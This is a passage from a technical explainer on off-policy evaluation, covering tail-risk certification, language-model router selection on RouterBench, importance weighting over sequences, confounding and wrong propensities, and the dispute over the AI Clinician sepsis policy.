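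Subtracting F̂(τ) from 1 gives a noisier estimate of a small over-budget probability u than averaging weighted over-budget indicators directly. F̂(τ) uses weighted in-budget indicators, which equal the weight if the outcome is within budget and 0 if it is not. Such an indicator equals W with probability about (1 − u)/W, so its mean square is W(1 − u), compared with Wu for an over-budget indicator. For u = 0.01, that is 99 times as large. Most of the noise comes from how often the action happened to appear in the log, which has nothing to do with late parcels.

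A site that stored only these indicators could not recover the lost information. Suppose the logging policy chose between two couriers with equal probability, so each weight is 2. An on-time parcel is recorded as (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on the courier, but a late parcel is recorded as (0, 0) whichever courier delivered it. If the site stored (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0), the first courier could have delivered both late parcels, or the second could have.

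Bourigault and Bourigault prove that any method that sees only the in-budget indicators for all the candidates must need more records, by a factor of about (1 − u)/u. Their proof is for a setting in which each candidate always takes its own rarely logged action, and it does not cover methods that also keep the weights, such as self-normalised estimates.

They also give sample sizes that are certain to be enough when γ is at most u/2:

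full log: n ≥ 32 W u L/γ²

in-budget indicators only: n ≥ 48 W (1 − u) L/γ²

Here L = ln(2K/δ*), and δ* is the smaller of δ and β/2, where β is the tolerated chance of missing a safe policy. Take W = 10, K = 10, u = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, with δ = 0.05 and β = 0.10, so that δ* = 0.05:

| Data kept | Too few for any method | Proven to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | fewer than about 600 | about 770,000 |
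| In-budget indicators only | fewer than about 118,000 | about 114 million |

The wide gaps between the columns show how loose the constants are. In simulations, an empirical Bernstein bound on a full log found and certified the safe policy 90% of the time with 4.7 to 5.4 times Wu ln(K/δ)/γ² records. In this example that would be roughly 100,000 to 115,000, far below 770,000. Discarding data still greatly increased the number of records needed. In a simulation with W = 32, K = 8 and the same u and γ, the method needed 307,000 records from full logs and 28 million from the in-budget indicators.

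A site that cannot keep its full log can avoid the penalty by storing two more numbers for each candidate: the sum of its weights and the sum of its squared weights. Then

Σ w 1{Y > τ} = Σ w − Σ w 1{Y ≤ τ}

and the same subtraction works for the squared weights. If the site also has the in-budget sums of w and w², this recovers exactly the same empirical Bernstein bound as the full log. It works only for candidates and budgets that the site chose before discarding the records. Bourigault and Bourigault do not show how often companies store only in-budget summaries, so the practical importance of the advice depends on that.

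### Routing requests among language models

They tested the difference on RouterBench, a public dataset with the quality and dollar cost of five language models' answers to 36,481 prompts. The action is the model that answers, and a policy, or router, picks a model for each prompt. They compared 32 routers and required that only a small share of requests exceed a cost budget. With a logging policy that picked models uniformly at random, an empirical Bernstein bound needed these log sizes to certify a router 90% of the time:

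| Permitted share over budget | Using over-budget records | Using in-budget indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 1% | 8,600 | more than 300,000 |

The choice of bound changed which router the system deployed. With a 5% limit and 3,640 logged requests, the bound based on over-budget records certified a router in every run, and average quality was 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best router that met the limit scored 0.614. The bound based on in-budget records certified a router in only 0.3% of runs. In the rest, the system fell back on the cheapest model, with a quality of about 0.305. The most accurate router scored 0.779 but went over budget on more than 90% of requests.

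The gap depends on the logging policy. When 80% of logged requests went to the fallback model and the rest to random models, the two versions needed 8,600 and 13,700 records for the 5% limit.

The winner's curse affects tail bounds too. In a stress test, all the routers slightly exceeded the limit. A betting bound with no correction for the number of candidates wrongly certified at least one of them in 26% of runs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. With the correction, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

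A second study required that at most 10% of answers to mathematics problems exceed 2,161 tokens (the word fragments that models generate), since long answers are slow and expensive. A betting bound computed from 9,800 logged requests certified a router, with an upper bound of 9.7% on the share of its answers over the limit. On 2,000 new problems, 5.1% of the router's answers exceeded the limit, and its accuracy was 90.2%. Always using the largest model in its reasoning mode would have put 53% of answers over the limit. It was also less accurate, at 88.2%, partly because the study cut answers off at 8,192 tokens.

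The certified router passed narrowly, and another valid bound computed from the same log did not certify any router. The certificate also depends on future problems coming from the same mix of sources as those in the log. It limits how many answers exceed the budget but not how far they exceed it, so a company that pays by the token might prefer a bound on CVaR.

A well-chosen logging policy can reduce the number of records needed. The ideal logging policy for judging a known target policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the target's probability of choosing it times the square root of the action's chance of exceeding the budget. On RouterBench, an approximation to this rule reduced the number of records the betting bound needed by a factor of 2.3 to 6.0 when the router's margin was 10–20% of the limit. In the mathematics study, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3.

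### Giving up some of the average

A policy with a better tail often has a worse average. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) compared 24 configurations of language models, each a combination of a model, an instruction and a sampling setting. Three other models scored the answers from 0 to 100 for qualities such as safety and truthfulness. The configuration with the highest average, 82.4, ranked 18th by its 10th percentile, which was 49.6. The configuration that the paper's method usually chose had an average of 78.6, which was 3.8 points lower, and a 10th percentile of 65.1, which was 15.5 points higher.

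Their method runs every candidate on the same prompts, so it needs no importance weights. It uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each candidate's 10th percentile, then tests the floors on 2,500 new prompts. It applies Holm's procedure to the 24 tests, starting with the strongest result and relaxing the threshold after each success. This certified 10.8 candidates per trial on average, compared with 7.4 when each test received an equal share of δ. The guarantee covers only the scores from the three judging models, so it does not bound actual harm if those models overlook a dangerous answer.

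Few organisations want the best possible tail regardless of how much average performance they lose, so Shihab and colleagues also describe a rule that picks the highest average among the candidates whose certified floor is high enough. In a separate test on simulated control tasks, choosing the highest floor reduced the average return by about 9%, and this rule recovered most of the loss. The RouterBench experiments used the same idea, choosing the router with the highest estimated quality among those certified to stay within budget.

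A company that can run new tests can focus them on the tail. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) use a small pilot study to find which steps of a process contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR, then run the remaining tests on those steps.

### Bad luck in the data

Random variation between training samples adds to tail risk when an organisation trains many policies. Suppose a retailer trains a separate policy for each of thousands of products. Half of the policies choose the fast courier, and half choose a slow one that always takes 22 days. Each courier has a CVaR of 22 days for the worst 5% of its own parcels. But the worst 5% of all the retailer's parcels consists of the 1% that take 52 days and another 4% that take 22, for an average of 28 days.

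Besbes and Rieger call the extra 6 days a sample-risk premium. Averages have no such premium, because the average over all parcels is the average of the policies' averages. They studied policies that choose the action that would have performed best on past data, and compared the policies' CVaR with that of a decision maker who knows the true distribution. In their numerical examples, the premium accounted for about 74–97% of the difference. These examples use complete data on past outcomes instead of a weighted log, and the premium shrinks with more data in the cases they computed. But a certificate for each policy's own tail would omit the premium, so a retailer that cares about its worst parcels overall has to measure the tail across all its policies together.

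## When is the bound useless or wrong?

A bound can be true but useless, or it can be false because one of its assumptions fails. Poor overlap causes most useless bounds, which are easy to recognise because the lower bound on the policy's value is close to 0. A false bound can look excellent, and a larger log often makes it worse.

### Weights that multiply

Overlap shrinks quickly when a policy makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a logging policy picks one of two treatments by coin flip at each of 20 steps, while the target policy has a fixed choice at every step. Each matching step multiplies a run's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, so a run that matches at all 20 steps has weight 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other run has weight 0. A log of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of containing a full match. Otherwise, the estimate and the lower bound are both 0, however good the policy is.

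Per-step weighting reduces the problem. A reward at step 3 can't depend on the actions at steps 4 to 20, so it needs only the first three weights. If ρₜ is the weight at step t and rₜ is the reward, the analyst replaces

ρ₁ρ₂…ρ₂₀ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀)

with

ρ₁r₁ + ρ₁ρ₂r₂ + … + ρ₁ρ₂…ρ₂₀r₂₀

If every step gives a reward of 1/20, so that the policy's true value is 1, per-step weighting lowers the standard deviation of a single-run estimate from 1,024 to 125, which is still far too high for a log of 1,000 runs. If the only reward comes at the end, such as a patient's survival, per-step weighting doesn't change the estimate.

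Doubly robust estimators add a predictive model. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended them from single decisions to sequences by correcting the model at every step, starting from the last:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and Q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward from taking action aₜ and following the target policy afterwards. V̂ is the average of those predictions over the target policy's choices. D₁ is the final estimate, which is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the propensities are correct and the analyst fitted the model on other records.

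A good model removes the noise from the logging policy's choice of actions, but not the noise in the outcomes. Suppose half of all patients survive the 20 steps, whatever treatment they get. Even with a perfect model, the standard deviation for one run is 512, compared with 724 for plain weighting. Jiang and Li prove that in certain settings no unbiased estimator has a lower variance unless the analyst assumes more about how the process works.

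### Bounds from value functions

One such assumption is that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov assumption). The analyst can then work with single steps instead of whole runs. The policy's Q-function, which Q̂ above approximates, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the target policy's choice there, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Every logged step gives a noisy test of this equation, whichever policy chose the action.

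Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn these tests into an interval:

1. Choose a class of candidate Q-functions.
2. For each candidate, calculate how far the two sides of the equation differ on each logged step, and combine the differences into one score. Squaring each difference would count random noise as error, so the score mostly multiplies differences from separate steps, giving more weight to steps in similar situations.
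3. Discard every candidate whose score is too high to be due to chance.
4. Report the lowest and highest policy value among the candidates that remain.

The method needs no propensities and never multiplies weights. Its threshold in step 3 grows with the square of the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), so for 20 steps the factor is 400 instead of a million.

The interval can miss the true value in either direction if the true Q-function is outside the chosen class or if the recorded state omits something relevant. A broader class is more likely to contain the true Q-function but widens the interval. As a partial test, Steier suggests fitting the value functions on some of the data and checking the Bellman equation on the rest. If the errors grow with the number of steps, the class is probably wrong.

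These methods need overlap too, though in a weaker form. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) study Q-functions that are weighted sums of known features. For large logs, they prove an error bound proportional to √(C ln(1/δ)/n), where C grows as the log's coverage of the features that matter for the target policy gets worse. Their result requires only that this class of functions contain the true Q-function. Most earlier analyses also required the class to be closed under the Bellman equation, meaning that putting any member into the right-hand side gives another member.

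### The fewest episodes that could be enough

If a bound is too loose, the analyst needs to know whether a better formula would help or whether the log simply contains too little information. Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, answers this for logs with known propensities. Call a procedure sound if it approves a policy that is no improvement with probability at most δ, whatever the environment. On average, every sound procedure needs at least

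ln(1/δ) / K*

episodes before it approves a policy that really is better. K* measures how different the true situation is from the most similar one in which the new policy is no improvement, holding the logging policy's propensities fixed. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

For the small site, we can ignore visitor features and treat all items other than A as one action. The closest situation with no improvement is then one where every item earns 0.40. K* is about 0.0090 per visit, so any sound procedure with δ = 0.05 needs at least about 330 visits on average to approve A. The gambler who bet on the difference between the policies needed about 730, so a better method could save at most about half of the visits.

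Wang also describes a method that approaches the minimum by betting that the new policy is better and placing extra bets on which actions the logging policy will take. The extra bets make no profit on average, but they can offset losses on the main bet, which allows larger stakes. Doubly robust corrections are bets of this kind, so they can bring a method closer to the minimum but can't lower the minimum itself.

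The experiments with δ = 0.001 included memory tasks, in which the target policy has to remember a cue for several steps, and randomly generated problems. Typical results, in median episodes until approval, were:

| Task | Minimum | Wang's method | Betting without the extra bets | LS | Empirical Bernstein | Capped empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
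| Memory, two-step delay | 151 | 200 | 442 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Random problem | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | not reached | 32,768 | 65,536 |

Across the memory tasks, the last three methods needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as Wang's method, or failed to approve the policy before the cutoff. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because Wang checked these bounds only each time the log doubled in size and corrected for repeated checks. The betting methods could stop after any episode, and the best betting method that used one number per episode needed only 1.05 to 2.65 times as many episodes as Wang's. Most of the gap therefore reflects how the three bounds used the data, and an LS user who checks a log once should not expect a gap this large.

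When overlap is missing, K* can be zero, and then no amount of data is enough to certify the new policy. Wang proves that certification is possible only if the new policy still beats the old one when every reward from an unlogged action is set to its worst possible value. Suppose A is worth 0.60 to everyone, but the logging policy never shows it to members. If members are a fifth of visitors, 0.48 of A's value remains, which is above the baseline of 0.40. If they are a third or more, at most 0.40 remains, and the site can never certify A from this log. Certification was impossible in 26 of 40 random problems with unlogged actions, although the new policy was better in 18 of those 26.

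Certifying a policy over long sequences is possible but can take a very large amount of data. In the coin-flip example, suppose the only reward comes at the end and the target policy is worth 0.60 against 0.40 for the logging policy. Without assumptions about how earlier steps affect later ones, every sound procedure needs at least 7.7 million runs on average. Assuming that the intermediate actions are irrelevant removes this requirement. In Wang's memory tasks, that assumption raised K* by a factor of 13 when the delay was three steps. But when Wang tested the faster procedure in an environment where the assumption was false, in every run it approved a policy that was no improvement.

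### Wrong propensities

If the recorded propensity is half the true one, the weight doubles, and so does the estimate. If the site recorded 0.05 for A instead of 0.1, the estimate would be 1.20 and the LS lower bound 0.846, well above A's true value of 0.60. If it recorded 0.2, the estimate would be 0.30 and the bound 0.184, which is loose but still valid. For rewards, the dangerous error is therefore recording too low a propensity, because it can push the lower bound above the true value.

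Both errors show up in the average weight, which is normally close to 1 but would be 2.0 with the first error and 0.5 with the second. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than about 0.2 in a log of this size. An average well above 1 means that some propensities are too low, while an average well below 1 can also come from missing overlap.

An average weight of 1 does not prove that the propensities are right, because errors can cancel. In the first section's example of keen shoppers and browsers, the true propensities were 0.16 and 0.04. If the site recorded 0.1 for everyone, the weights would still average 1, but the estimate would be 0.60 instead of 0.45. The analyst can catch this by averaging the weights within each group, which gives 1.6 for the keen shoppers and 0.4 for the browsers.

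The best fix is for the system to record the probability it uses when it makes each choice. If the analyst has to estimate propensities afterwards, doubly robust estimators offer some protection, because they are right in large samples if either the propensities or the reward model is right. They do not restore a finite-sample guarantee, but a cruder correction can. If the true propensities could be up to 20% higher than the recorded ones, the analyst can raise every recorded propensity by 20%. No weight is then too large, so the lower bound is valid. For A, the bound falls from 0.430 to 0.351, which is too low to show that A beats the current policy.

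### Hidden causes

Now suppose that the site never recorded who was a keen shopper, and that a staff member who could tell chose the items. The apparent propensity of A is 0.1 for everyone, the weights average 1 in every group the analyst can form, and the estimate is again 0.60 instead of 0.45. Her LS bound of 0.430 happens to be true. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.543, which is false, because a larger log shrinks the margin for sampling error without reducing the bias from the hidden cause.

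The error can make an action look better or worse than it is. Here A looks too good because keen shoppers saw it more often. In hospitals, sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so a helpful drug can look harmful and a policy that withholds it can look good.

No calculation on the log can rule out hidden causes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, conclude that researchers must rely on experts in the field to judge whether the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They add that a factor can be in the database and still be lost when the analyst summarizes a patient's history.

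A worst-case calculation can allow for the hidden influence if that influence is limited. Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), assume the true odds of each action differ from the apparent odds by at most a factor Γ, then find the weights within that range that make the policy look worst. On the site's log, the apparent odds of A are 1 to 9. With Γ = 2, the true propensity could be as high as 2/11, so the correct weight for a rewarded record could be as low as 5.5 instead of 10. The estimate falls to 0.33 before any allowance for sampling error.

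The analyst can't get Γ from the log but can work out how large it must be to change the decision. For A, a Γ of about 1.6 is enough to bring the estimate down to 0.40. Someone who knows how staff chose the items can then judge whether an influence that strong is plausible.

With many decisions, the adjustment for hidden confounding has the same problem as the importance weights, because the factors from each decision multiply. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation for Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong et al., 2020) showed that even slight hidden confounding at every step can heavily bias the estimate. It also derived more useful bounds for cases where the confounding affects only one decision, such as a doctor's first choice of treatment.

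### Change over time and dependent records

A bound applies to the period in which the log was collected. Suppose 40 of A's 60 rewards came in the first 500 visits and the other 20 in the last 500, and A was shown 50 times in each half. Its reward rate has fallen from 0.80 to 0.40, so a bound of 0.430 on its average value may already be too high for next week. If its value rises instead, the bound is merely cautious.

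Comparing the two halves reveals this change, since they differ by about four standard errors. The site can then use only recent records, which loosens the bound. The site can't detect a change that happens after the log ends. If both policies get worse together, the new one may still be the better choice.

Dependence between records usually makes bounds too narrow, without pushing the estimate up or down. If 1,000 visits come from 100 regular customers, the log may contain much less information than 1,000 visits from different people. Treating each customer as one record fixes this. If the standard error is much larger after regrouping, the original bound was too narrow.

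A logging policy that learns as it collects data creates another kind of dependence. The betting argument handles this when the target policy is fixed, as in Haddouche and Sakhi. But the policy under evaluation may also be a learning algorithm, whose later choices depend on earlier chance outcomes. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary t-intervals for such an algorithm's average reward can fail much more often than δ allows, which leads to false claims that the algorithm beats a baseline.

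To repair this, they estimate each action's reward distribution from the log and run the algorithm many times in a simulator built from those estimates. They then widen the interval according to how much the simulated average reward changes with the estimates. This kept the error rate at its intended level in their tests, including one based on a trial of payments for taking phone surveys in Uganda. The guarantee holds only if the log is large, the logging policy explored enough, and each action's reward distribution stays the same.

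### A reward that misstates the goal

A valid bound on the wrong reward can still lead to a bad decision. Companies often use clicks as the reward because purchase data takes weeks to arrive, but an action that attracts clicks may reduce purchases. The danger grows when an algorithm searches for the policy with the most clicks, because it favours actions that get more clicks than their value warrants.

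Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack built a simulated example with five messages. The recorded reward was the true outcome plus a bonus for each message, with the largest bonus for the worst message. The correlation between recorded reward and true outcome was +0.77 across users, but −1.0 across the averages for the five messages. Choosing the message with the highest recorded reward gave a true outcome 50% lower than choosing at random and 67% lower than choosing the best message.

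A company can check this by waiting until the true outcome is known for part of the log, averaging both measures for each action, and comparing how they rank the actions. The result is often unclear when there are few actions. In Thumbtack's system, the rank correlation was −0.80, but its confidence interval was wide because there were only five messages. Lee and colleagues stop if the correlation is clearly negative and otherwise proceed to a live test. A company can also compute the bound on the true outcome, using only records old enough for that outcome to be known.

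### The sepsis policy

A well-known medical study had several of these problems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a treatment policy learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

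The researchers built 500 versions of the policy, each from a random 80% of the data, and judged each version on the remaining 20% with self-normalised importance weights and a bootstrap. They chose the version with the highest 95% lower bound, which was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors' decisions. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals, which protects against the winner's curse in choosing among 500 versions. The median bootstrap estimate there was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

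An estimate of 84.5 is surprisingly high. If we ignore the small discount for later outcomes, it corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, half the 16.4% that those hospitals recorded. According to the paper, attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed.

The clearest warning was in the paper's own results, which included, for comparison, an estimate of the value of never giving either drug. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance weighting ignores patients whom the doctors treated differently from the policy being judged, so hard cases don't lower a policy's score when the policy's treatment differs from the doctors'.

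Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy was misleading because it drew only on the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias had inflated the estimate for their own policy, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They argued that a strong bias would have led the policy to recommend no treatment in most cases. This makes a strong bias less likely, but it doesn't show that the 84.5 figure is accurate. If a method can rank withholding treatment above normal care, its other rankings need outside evidence before anyone relies on them.

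They also replied that their policy avoids rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. But the weights depend on whole sequences of decisions, which averaged about 14 steps in the Boston data. Even if doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, only about one 14-step sequence in 16,000 would match throughout.

To avoid zero weights, the original study had softened the policy so that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If the other 24 actions share that 1% equally, a single disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would. Most patients therefore had almost no effect on the calculation.

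Gottesman and colleagues had already measured this effect on similar data. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, only 25 on average had a weight above zero under a learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others.

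The propensities were another weakness, because nobody had recorded the probability with which a doctor would choose each dose. Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate it from the same grouping into 750 states. When they repeated the evaluation with 500 alternative estimates of the doctors' policy, the learned policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. They explained that their selection procedure would have discarded the versions with low estimates, but choosing propensities that make a policy look good is a form of the winner's curse.

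The bootstrap did not provide a strict guarantee either. In their reply, they acknowledged that the interval might be biased but described the method as safe enough for healthcare. They cited Hanna and colleagues, but Hanna and colleagues prefer exact methods when safety is critical. An exact bound would probably have been vacuous here because so few patients had any weight.

As further evidence, the study reported that patients died least often when their actual doses matched the recommended ones. But this pattern appears whether or not the policy is any good. Gottesman and colleagues had found it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. It arises because sicker patients receive larger doses, and the way researchers had grouped the doses made most recommendations look small by comparison.

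Some of the criticism was weaker. Jeter and colleagues retrained the system and showed that it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But they had built a different policy, because they used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They also objected that the reward ignored short-term goals such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that different blood-pressure targets had made no difference to deaths in earlier trials, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen survival. Their choice of reward seems safer on this point.

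The four-hour steps are harder to defend. Jeter and colleagues note that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor, all within one step. The record then shows normal blood pressure and a drug, but not the emergency that led to it, so the summary itself creates a hidden cause. The original researchers conceded that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise. They also stressed that the system was far from ready to recommend doses to patients and needed prospective testing first.

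### Sepsis research since 2019

Later researchers disagreed about whether such estimates were worth computing. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented a successor, AI Clinician II, and reported that it beat both the doctors and the original policy on three estimators. One estimator capped each patient's weight at 10¹⁰, far too high to stop a few patients from dominating the result. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) left out statistical off-policy evaluation, arguing that an obviously bad policy could score very well.

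*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) built a tool that shows clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations alongside a patient's history, and noted that reliable benchmarks for the newer sepsis policies "remain elusive". *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) asked whether doctors' actions help predict how the disease will progress, as a way to judge whether a policy can feasibly be learned from such records. The 2026 study of language-model sepsis policies still had the overlap problem, with a tiny effective sample size.
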